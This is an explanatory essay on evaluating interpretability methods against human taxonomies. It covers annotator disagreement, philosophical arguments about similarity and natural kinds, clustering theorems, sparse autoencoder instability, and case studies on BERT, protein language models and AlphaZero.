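If people disagree about the labels, even a perfect latent can't score 1.0. For example, the two annotators who each marked 20 words as animals had 14 in common, so a latent that reproduced the first annotator's judgments exactly would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.70 against the second's. An evaluator who didn't know about this limit might reject a latent that does as well as a person.

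Agreement between people is not a strict upper limit on a program's score. *WiC = TSV = WSD* notes that some programs have passed the 70% agreement figure for word senses. For example, suppose every item has a right answer, each annotator independently finds it 84% of the time, and two wrong annotators never give the same answer. Two annotators will then agree on about 70% of items, but a program that is always right will match either one on 84%. If the reference combines several annotators' answers, the program can score higher still.

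A more informative test is whether a model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. On the 307 items with original WordNet senses, the average kappa was 0.600 between two lexicographers and 0.551 between a lexicographer and a leading language model, a small but statistically significant gap. With Glite's merged senses, the figures were 0.805 and 0.812, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models' accuracy on these items was only 66%, but that is close to how well the experts match each other.

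Researchers can make this comparison only if they keep each annotator's answer. Philippov and colleagues kept a label when at least two lexicographers agreed, so for 183 of the 307 items the official label leaves out a third expert's different answer. They dropped another 29 items because all three chose differently. But they released every individual choice, so an evaluator can score a model against each lexicographer separately, or count an answer as wrong only when no expert gave it. An evaluator could also check whether the annotators fall into camps, as people might when sorting food by kind or by occasion.

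Because several annotators cost more than one, the team reviewed only 363 of the 4,917 items. Using several language models instead would be cheaper, but it would not measure how far people agree. The models' average kappa with one another was 0.932 on the merged senses, well above that of any pair that included a person. Philippov and colleagues attribute this to the models making the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data.

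## Is there one correct hierarchy to find?

People sort the same things differently, but some of them could be mistaken, so disagreement alone doesn't show that no sorting is correct. If one correct hierarchy existed, evaluators could pick the reference taxonomy closest to it and treat any departure as an error. Several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that no such hierarchy exists, or that nobody can find it without first deciding what matters. Even if they are right, a particular neural network might still have a hierarchy of its own.

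### Counting shared properties

The most general argument comes from the physicist Satosi Watanabe, who published it in 1969. Its name, the ugly duckling theorem, refers to its odd consequence that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. The argument has five steps:

1. Things belong together if they are more similar to each other than to other things.
2. Two things are more similar the more properties they share.
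3. Every set of things defines a property, namely belonging to that set.
4. Any two things belong together to the same number of sets.
5. So no two things are more similar than any other two, and no grouping is better than another.

Step 4 can be checked by counting. A sparrow, a robin and a wheelbarrow form eight sets: the empty set, three sets with one member, three with two, and one with all three. Any two of the three appear together in two of these sets, their own pair and the full set, so the sparrow shares as many sets with the wheelbarrow as with the robin.

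For $n$ objects, we can build every set that contains two chosen objects by putting both in and then deciding, for each of the other $n-2$, whether to include it. That gives

$$\underbrace{2\times 2\times\cdots\times 2}_{n-2} = 2^{\,n-2}$$

sets, whichever two objects we chose. With ten objects, each pair shares 256 of the 1,024 sets.

The natural reply is to reject step 3 and count only sensible properties, but then the choice of properties decides the result. Even a very short list can be rewritten in a way that changes which things are alike:

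| Animal | Flies | Is a mammal | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | yes | yes | no |
| Sparrow | yes | no | yes |
| Mouse | no | yes | yes |

If we compare the animals on "flies" and "is a mammal", the bat matches each of the others on one feature, and the sparrow and the mouse match on neither. If we replace "is a mammal" with "flies or is a mammal, but not both", the sparrow matches each of the others on one feature, and the bat and the mouse match on neither. The two descriptions carry the same information, because anyone who has one can work out the other. The replacement feature looks contrived, but the theorem gives no reason to exclude it.

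### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached the same count around 1970 in "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He also argued more broadly that "similar" means nothing definite until we name the respect in which things are similar, just as "moving" means nothing definite without a frame of reference. Which respects matter depends on who is comparing the things. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice a suitcase's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and its owner about its destination.

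Naming the respect also makes the claim of similarity redundant. Saying that a bat and a mouse are similar in being mammals means only that both are mammals. Goodman thinks that weighing several respects against each other doesn't help, because their importance changes with the situation. Two glasses of clear liquid look more alike than either does to a glass of red liquid. But if one clear glass holds water, the other holds hydrochloric acid, and the red one holds water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person will group the clear water with the red.

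Another of Goodman's examples applies to clustering, which usually starts from similarities between pairs. One disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Likewise, each pair of words in a cluster could be similar even if the words as a group have nothing in common that an annotator could name.

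Biologists met this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when a movement called numerical taxonomy tried to classify organisms by computer without relying on theory. According to *Similarity* (2010), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the method produced too many classifications, because different ways of summarising the measurements gave different groups. Researchers also had to choose how similar two organisms must be to belong to the same group. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, and other biologists 90%, 95% or even 99%. Biologists still use the algorithms and find them useful, but the classifications depend on human choices.

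### Natural kinds

Defenders of correct groupings reply that some properties are better than others because they support predictions. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers share endless properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms. We can infer almost nothing else about an object from that property, but if we know that something is a bird, we can infer that it probably has feathers, lays eggs and builds a nest.

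In "Natural Kinds" (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine tied kinds to this sort of prediction. He suggested that natural selection gave people an innate sense of similarity that works well enough for everyday guesses, and that science gradually replaces it with better standards. Richard Boyd, another philosopher, later explained why the predictions work. He described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding and common descent. No single property is required, so a bird that can't fly is still a bird.

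This reply defeats step 3 of Watanabe's argument, since nothing holds the set "sparrow and wheelbarrow" together. It is less clear whether it also yields one correct hierarchy. Living things are the best case, because evolution mostly branches and so produces a tree. But most people use a different tree. Salmon are more closely related to robins than to sharks, so a hierarchy based strictly on descent has no group that contains all fish and leaves out birds. An evaluator who places salmon and shark under "fish", and robin elsewhere, has chosen a criterion other than descent. For furniture or food, there is no comparable process that could have produced a single tree.

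The philosopher John Dupré holds that kinds are real but that a thing can belong to more than one system of them, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Botanists traditionally placed garlic and onions in the lily family, while cooks separate them from lilies and from each other. The botanists' classification supports predictions about flowers and ancestry, and the cooks' supports predictions about flavour. Similarly, knowing that a bagel is bread suggests that it contains flour, and knowing that it is a breakfast food suggests when a café will sell it.

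This kind of pluralism still allows for mistakes. An evaluator can fault a latent that fires only on sparrows and wheelbarrows, because no useful prediction seems to follow from that group. But a botanist's reference taxonomy isn't enough reason to fault a latent that sorts plants as a cook would. The evaluator would also need a reason to think the model should sort plants like a botanist, such as that its users are botanists.

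### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose researchers have settled which respects matter and have turned them into distances between items. Even then, the distances may not determine the groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take distances as input and return one division of the items into groups. Kleinberg set out three properties that such a method ought to have:

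- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number, as when we convert miles to kilometres, doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** the method can produce any possible division of the items, given suitable distances.
- **Consistency:** the groups don't change if we move members of the same group closer together and members of different groups further apart.

No method can have all three properties. By richness, some set of distances, D, makes the method put every item in one group, and another set, E, makes it leave every item on its own. Since all pairs are in the same group under D, consistency requires the method to still return one group if we shrink any of those distances. Suppose we multiply all the distances in E by a number small enough that each falls below its counterpart in D. The method must then leave every item on its own, by scale invariance, but also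 put them all in one group, by consistency, which is impossible.

Natural methods can satisfy any two of the properties, so in practice researchers give one up, often without noticing. Dalvi and colleagues gave up richness when they fixed the number of clusters at 1,000, because their method could then never return 999. A method that joins everything within a fixed distance gives up scale invariance.

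One reply is that Kleinberg's consistency requirement is too strong. *Clustering Redemption* (2018) describes a case in which moving members of one cluster closer together splits it into two tight subclusters. Reporting one more cluster would then be natural, but consistency forbids it.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), give a similar example with six clusters that form three pairs. If the pairs move further apart, three clusters become a better division than the original six. They conclude that the axioms should apply to a score for clusterings instead of to the method that produces them. Consistency then requires only that such a change never lowers the score of the original clustering, so another clustering may still come to score higher.

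They prove that scores with all three properties exist. One is the relative margin, which picks a central item for each group and computes, for each other item $x$,

$$\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest centre}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the second-nearest centre}}$$

The score is the average of these ratios, with the centres chosen to minimise it. A lower score is better. Converting miles to kilometres multiplies both distances in the ratio by the same number, so the score stays the same.

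This removes the contradiction but doesn't single out one best clustering, because several scores satisfy the axioms and they can disagree. Another of Ackerman and Ben-David's scores, the weakest link, is the longest hop needed to connect any two members of a group through other members, divided by the shortest distance between groups. Suppose we want to split nine items on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, into two groups. Lower is better for both scores. Separating the item at 9 has a weakest link of 0.5, compared with 2 for a cut between 3 and 4. The relative margin is lower for the cut between 3 and 4, at 0.36 compared with 0.40.

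### One answer, if the output is a tree

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, avoid the contradiction in a different way. Their methods return a whole tree, in which each pair of items joins at some height. They ask for three things:

- Two items on their own, a distance $\delta$ apart, join at height $\delta$.
- Moving items closer together never makes any pair join at a greater height. (The formal condition also covers maps from one set of items to another.)
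- No pair joins at a height below the smallest distance in the data.

Exactly one method satisfies all three, and it is an old one called single linkage. Two items join at the smallest height $r$ for which someone could travel from one to the other through the data in hops no longer than $r$:

$$u(x,x') = \min_{\text{chains from } x \text{ to } x'}\ \max_{\text{hops in the chain}} d$$

For example, items at 0, 1, 2 and 4 on a line give a tree in which the first three join at height 1 and the last joins them at height 2.

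This result is encouraging for anyone hoping for one correct hierarchy, but it favors single linkage, which practitioners generally avoid. Single linkage can join unrelated items if a chain of small steps between neighbors connects them. Carlsson and Mémoli show that it gives the same tree for points spaced evenly along a line as for points that are all equally far apart, though the second group is much more compact. If a model's activations changed in small steps from "sparrow" through "aeroplane" to "wheelbarrow", single linkage would join all of them at a low height in the tree.

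Practitioners usually prefer average linkage or complete linkage, which tend to produce more coherent groups. Complete linkage compares two groups by their most distant members. But both methods are unstable. With three points at 0, 1 and 2, complete linkage joins all three at height 1 if it treats ties evenly. If we move the last point to 2.1, that point joins the others only at height 2.1.

The tree is also unique only for a given set of distances, which depend on researchers' choices. They can use the angle between two lists of activations or the straight-line distance, and they can take the activations from any layer. Park and colleagues whitened the word vectors before comparing them, and this kind of rescaling can change which words are closest to each other. Goodman's question about respects therefore also applies to the choice of distance.

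von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, conclude that researchers can't evaluate a clustering without knowing why someone wants it. They argue against treating clustering as a mathematical problem that is independent of its application. This doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because once someone states the purpose, some clusterings serve it better than others. A researcher who wants to delete everything a model knows about one species needs narrow groups, and one who wants to know whether the model treats animals differently from machines needs broad ones.

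### Does a model have a hierarchy of its own?

Interpretability researchers could accept all this and still hope for a single answer, because they want to know how one particular network groups things, and the network either uses a grouping or it doesn't. A stronger hope is that networks and people arrive at the same groupings because those groupings reflect how the world is structured.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, is a version of the stronger hope. It combines three claims. First, a small summary of most physical systems captures nearly everything about them that matters far away. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in daily life. Third, many different kinds of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. In symbols, if $X$ is the full state of a system and $Y$ is something distant from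 it, there is a short summary $f(X)$ such that

$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but its effect on the rest of the room depends almost entirely on a few quantities, such as the gas's temperature, pressure and volume. Anyone predicting what the balloon will do has reason to learn those quantities and ignore individual molecules.

If the hypothesis holds, a human taxonomy would be a rough copy of the groupings a good model should have, and comparing the two would make sense. Like Boyd's account, the hypothesis explains useful concepts by the structure of the world. But it doesn't clearly imply a single hierarchy, since "bread" and "breakfast food" can both be good summaries for different predictions. Observers with different interests may also need different summaries, because which distant effects count depends on the observer.

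It is hard to tell from language models whether there is one correct hierarchy. Nava and Wyart found that word co-occurrence alone reproduces much of WordNet's geometry, which would lead different models towards similar groupings. But people's categories shape the text they write, so a language model that groups birds as people do may have learned the grouping from their writing.

Wentworth also argues that researchers can't properly test an interpretability method without an exact definition, or "True Name", of what it is looking for. On this view, testing whether a method finds a network's representation of cars would require an exact definition of a car, and a WordNet entry is only a stand-in for one. By the same argument, methods can be tested on small networks trained to do modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) because mathematicians can define every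 part of the task exactly.

The requirement may be too strict for most everyday concepts. For example, people in the *Natural categories* study couldn't agree on whether bookends are furniture. If "furniture" has no sharp boundary, no exact definition can be right, and a method that found a fuzzy furniture concept in a model might have described that concept accurately.

### Different runs, different latents

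If a network had one set of concepts and sparse autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on that network should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in another, choosing the pairs to maximize their average similarity.

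Each latent has two directions, one that determines when it fires and one that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if both directions matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

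Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. Its closest match in the other run fired on characters inside longer words. An evaluator who trained only the second autoencoder could have wrongly concluded that the method can't find a concept of country names in citations.

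In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had missed some information altogether. Others mostly repeated what the smaller autoencoders already represented.

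They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's latent directions. This broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training for sparsity can produce such combined latents. Suppose the inputs are shapes of three kinds in three colours. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, would describe every input, but two would have to fire each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire, so a large autoencoder may learn "blue square" and have no latent for "blue".

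Feature splitting suggests a tree, with each narrow latent under a single broad one, but Leask and colleagues found that some latents in the larger dictionary were close to several in the smaller one. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", which fits a lattice but not a tree. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, much as von Luxburg and colleagues advise for clustering.

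### Is the instability in the model or the tool?

These results show that a standard autoencoder doesn't reliably find the same set of concepts each time it is trained. The network could still have a single set, since it is the same in every run and only the autoencoder changes. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many solutions that are each better than anything nearby, so different starting weights lead to different solutions.

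The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any latent there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

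An older design, which penalises the total size of the activations, did much better on this measure. With about the same number of active latents, 81% of its latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK latents, though only to about 8%.

The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for how rarely they fire. They also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

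Taken together, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. In the same way, two maps can describe one field, one using north and east and the other using north-east and north-west. To test whether this could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions, of which 80 were in general positions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the underlying directions were the same throughout.

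That experiment shows that autoencoders can disagree even when a correct list exists. It doesn't show that real networks have such a list, and the authors say their explanation may not cover every unstable latent. If a network uses a whole plane with no preferred directions, no division of the plane into separate concepts is correct, so a better autoencoder wouldn't find one.

Agreement between runs is some evidence that a latent reflects what the model learned. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. But agreement can't show that a latent is the right unit. Every run is trained to keep few latents active, so "blue square" could reappear as a single latent each time even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Two runs could also share most of their latents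 and still arrange them differently, since feature absorption can break a link in one run but not in another. Evaluators who compare an autoencoder's hierarchy with WordNet should therefore repeat the comparison across several seeds and dictionary sizes. A mismatch that appears in only one autoencoder is probably due to that autoencoder and is weak evidence about how the model groups things.

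## What if a model's group matches no human category?

A mismatch that appears in every seed and dictionary size still has several possible causes. Suppose a latent in a language model fires on "sparrow", "bat" and "moth" in every run, a group that WordNet lacks. There are four possible explanations:

- The method failed. The model may have no such group, and the autoencoder made one because its training objective rewarded it.
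- The list is incomplete. It lacks a category of a kind that it otherwise covers, as ADE20k lacked shop windows.
- The list records a different aspect. WordNet sorts animals largely by ancestry, and the latent sorts them by how they move.
- The model groups things in a way that people don't, so no human list would contain the group.

All four give the same low score, but only in the first case should the evaluator reject the latent.

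### The same problem in network science

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, analysed this ambiguity in a neighbouring field. Community detection algorithms divide a network into groups using only its links, such as who spends time with whom. Researchers often test the algorithms on networks whose members carry labels, such as a person's gender or a gene's function, and treat the labels as ground truth. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, tested popular algorithms this way on a collection of networks and found that all of them matched the labels poorly.

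Peel and colleagues point out that a poor match between an algorithm's groups and the labels can have several causes, though most researchers assume that the algorithm failed. The labels may have nothing to do with the network's links, they may reflect a different aspect of the network, or the network may have no groups at all.

Peel and colleagues' main example is a karate club of 34 people that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers usually take the factions as the right answer. Peel and colleagues scored many two-way divisions of the club with a stochastic blockmodel, in which the chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups. A division close to the factions scored well, but a very different one, which separated leaders from followers, scored higher. Under a variant of the model that allows for some people having more links than others, the best-scoring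 division was closer to the factions. An evaluator with the faction labels would therefore prefer the variant, but one with a list of the club's four officers might prefer the original for the same network.

Most algorithms also put one member in the "wrong" faction. He had more ties to the president's group but joined the instructor's, because going with the president would have meant starting again as a novice two weeks before his black belt exam. The algorithms grouped him correctly by his friendships, even though the result didn't match his label.

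Let $T$ be the true groups that produced the links, $C$ the algorithm's groups, $M$ the labels, and $d$ the distance between two divisions. Researchers want to know $d(T,C)$ but measure $d(M,C)$. A large $d(M,C)$ can mean that the algorithm missed the true groups or that the labels differ from them. Peel and colleagues also prove that the links alone can't determine $T$, because processes with different true groups can produce the same network.

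### Testing whether a list is relevant

One explanation is easy to test. If the labels have nothing to do with the network, shuffling them should make no difference. Peel and colleagues' test, the blockmodel entropy significance test, has three steps:

1. Group the members by label and compute how many bits it takes to record the links, given how common links are within and between the groups.
2. Shuffle the labels among the members many times and repeat the calculation.
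3. Report the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels. This is the p-value.

The number of bits, or entropy, is

$$H=\sum_{r\le s}N_{rs}\,h\!\left(\frac{m_{rs}}{N_{rs}}\right),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $N_{rs}$ is the number of pairs with one member in group $r$ and the other in group $s$, and $m_{rs}$ is the number of those pairs with a link.

For example, suppose six people form two trios of friends, with one friendship between the trios. If the labels match the trios, every pair within a group are friends, so recording those pairs takes no bits. Only one of the nine pairs between the groups are friends, and recording those nine pairs takes 4.5 bits. Each of the other nine ways to split the six people into two threes takes 14.4 bits in total. The p-value is therefore 1 in 10, the lowest possible with so few people.

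The team applied the test to three networks within a law firm, covering friendship, shared work and advice. Four of five attributes of the lawyers were each significantly related to at least two of the networks, so no single attribute could be the ground truth. The fifth, the law school they had attended, was not significantly related to any. The team also tested nine networks of malaria genes, where the labels recorded which parasite's genome each gene came from. Eight p-values were between 0.06 and 0.59 and one was 0.02. Nine tests would produce at least one value that low about 17% of the time by chance, which fits the team's conclusion that the labels are irrelevant.

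A small p-value shows that a relationship exists, but not that it is strong. To test whether relevant labels and detected groups reflect different structures, Peel and colleagues start from the labels and gradually let the algorithm move members to better-fitting groups. If the fit improves steadily, the labels are a rough version of the algorithm's groups. If it stays flat and then jumps, the two divisions reflect different structures. In the friendship network, the fit improved steadily from the law school labels, while the path from office location passed through another good division. But the law school labels had failed the shuffling test, so steady improvement alone doesn't show that the labels are relevant.

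The shuffling test can also be applied to language models. Nava and Wyart did a similar test and found that Gemma 2B's word vectors fit WordNet's tree much better with the original labels than with shuffled ones. WordNet is therefore relevant to at least that model, and a mismatch such as the flying-animals latent needs another explanation.

### BERT's unmatched clusters

Dalvi and colleagues faced this question in 2022 when they compared 1,000 clusters of words from BERT's last layer with ten kinds of ready-made label. Their purity threshold required at least 90% of a cluster's words to carry the same label for a match.

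| Labels | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 297 |
| Letter case, such as capitalised words | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Tags for how a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
| Types of phrase | 63 |
| WordNet categories | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequences | 20 |
| LIWC, a word list made by psychologists | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

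When the team merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned grammatical categories at a coarser level. But merging tags can't lower the share of matches, since a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns. To show that the nine broad tags suit BERT especially well, they would have had to compare those tags with random merges, as Philippov and colleagues did for word senses.

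The WordNet figure is low partly because it comes from the last layer. WordNet and LIWC matched more clusters in the early layers. Which model best matches human categories also depends on the list of categories used. Clusters from two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, matched most of the grammatical labels more often than BERT's did, but BERT's matched WordNet and LIWC more often.

By contrast, the annotators found 243 of their 279 clusters (87%) meaningful. They used 174 different labels to describe them, of which 152 concerned meaning. (The paper's appendix gives 183.) Two clusters of decimal numbers show why the ready-made lists missed so much. One contained percentages and the other sums of money, but both matched the same part-of-speech tag, "cardinal number". Other clusters, such as one that mixed singular and plural nouns for foods and plants, fitted only a combination of labels.

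So if the annotators' judgments are reliable, the lists were often too coarse for BERT or covered the wrong aspect. The annotators' average kappa was 0.61, but this compares each annotator with the final agreed label, which that annotator had helped decide. The annotators probably agreed less with one another.

### Building the hierarchy upwards

Dalvi and colleagues also took their hierarchy from the clusters and not from a dictionary. The clustering algorithm starts with every word occurrence in its own group. At each step it merges the two groups, A and B, that add least to the total spread within groups:

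$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert \mathbf{c}_A-\mathbf{c}_B\rVert^2$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups and $\mathbf{c}_A$ and $\mathbf{c}_B$ are their average activations. The merges form a tree. For 187 of the clusters, the team showed annotators the neighbouring cluster in the tree and asked whether the two would form a meaningful group. The annotators said yes for 142 (76%). For example, US rock bands and UK rock bands combine into rock bands.

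This question tests only one step up the tree. The annotators added the higher levels in the team's labels, such as ice hockey under sport and sport under entertainment, following instructions to write labels in that form.

### Reasons found afterwards

The larger weakness is that people tend to find a reason for a group of words they are shown. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". The paper calls it "feminine roles" and concludes that BERT associates housekeeping with women. That may be right, but "people who look after a household" fits the words just as well. The annotators judged only BERT's own clusters, so nobody knows how many random groups of nouns they would also have called meaningful.

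A label is more convincing if it correctly predicts whether words its writer had not seen belong to the cluster. If the cluster is about gender, "actress" should fall into it and "butler" should not. If it is about households, the reverse should be true. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to clusters, with 75% precision on held-out data. This shows that the clusters have stable boundaries in BERT's activations, but not that the human labels describe the clusters accurately.

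Later studies extended the approach to other models, including models of program code, and replaced the annotators with language models. This makes it easier to label every cluster, but the weakness remains because a language model will also produce a plausible name for nearly any group. GPT-4o's mistake with the "<" sign in a code cluster was one such name. As with human annotators, the remedy is to test each name on examples that the language model didn't see when it wrote the name.

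### When the list was missing an entry

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) ran such a test on ESM-2, a protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on each of the model's six layers and compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, while at most 46 neurons did in any layer.

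Simon and Zou had to change the score to get a fair comparison. One latent fires on two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 because it missed the rest of each region. They counted a region as found if the latent fired anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1.0. Without this change, many narrow latents would have looked like mismatches.

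Swiss-Prot's concepts label under 20% of the latents across the layers. For a sample of 1,200 latents, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to describe each latent using information about proteins that activate it to different degrees. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.72. Prediction accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well a latent matched Swiss-Prot, so many of the unmatched latents are probably not noise.

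Some apparent errors turned out to be labels missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One latent activates on a particular amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label. The exception had a similar-looking region, and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix pattern in that protein. A second latent led to a protein missing its label for an enzyme region called peptidase S1, which InterPro also confirms. A third suggests binding sites in certain bacterial enzymes, but nobody has verified those yet.

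Simon and Zou write that such false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but they describe only a few cases and don't report how many false positives they checked. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asks whether a standard search for similar proteins would have found the missing labels anyway. If so, the latent is less useful for discovery, but it still shows that a low score can come from gaps in the list.

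Gaps are likely in this field because annotation is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a major database contained only about 350 short functional patterns in 2025. Where there is no second database to check against, latents can only be used to identify candidates. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments, found latents that point to known causes of heat resistance and also to amino acids that nobody had linked to it. Laboratory work is needed to show whether those amino acids matter.

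### Chess ideas without names

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong matches between human chess concepts and its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

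They started from positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. For each such pair, they looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the network's activations that scores the better line at least as high at every move:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ \ge\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

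Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_t$ and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_t$ are the activations after move $t$ of the better and worse lines, respectively. Minimising the total size of the entries keeps most of them at zero. Many of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so the team filtered them twice.

The student in the teaching filter was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions that exemplify the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain came from the concept and not just from having a stronger teacher. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter kept a direction only if components of AlphaZero's games could rebuild it better than components of human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

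Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The authors call the average gain statistically significant, but a cruder test that counts only the direction of change is less conclusive. If teaching had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The grandmaster experiment also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, although the student network experiment did. The authors acknowledge that the lessons may simply have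 prompted players to look for stranger moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

Nobody has a good name for these concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen at once. The weakness later makes a queen sacrifice work. Each part is familiar, but the grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle on the same concept "not natural". The authors admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common.

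### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the need for words by teaching with examples, but *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words. If researchers call a neuron the "sentiment neuron", they assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds them that the two concepts probably differ. A useful new word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often, and people could combine it with ordinary language.

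The demonstration adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the model stays the same, so its behaviour changes only when somebody uses the word. Two of the words added to Google's Gemma stood for human concepts. One made the model follow instructions about length far more often, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, but its guesses were more spread out when the prompt included the second word.

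A third word went in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the team trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When then asked for an answer that was "extremely" this word, Gemma gave answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". In one of the "not" cases, Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe.

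The authors reply to four objections:

- Larger models will come to share human concepts. They answer that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap.
- Existing words can describe any concept. They agree that a description may be possible, but say it could be too long to use, as if we had to explain "house" every time we mentioned one.
- A complete map of a model's parts would be enough. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a worm's nervous system and still don't understand it.
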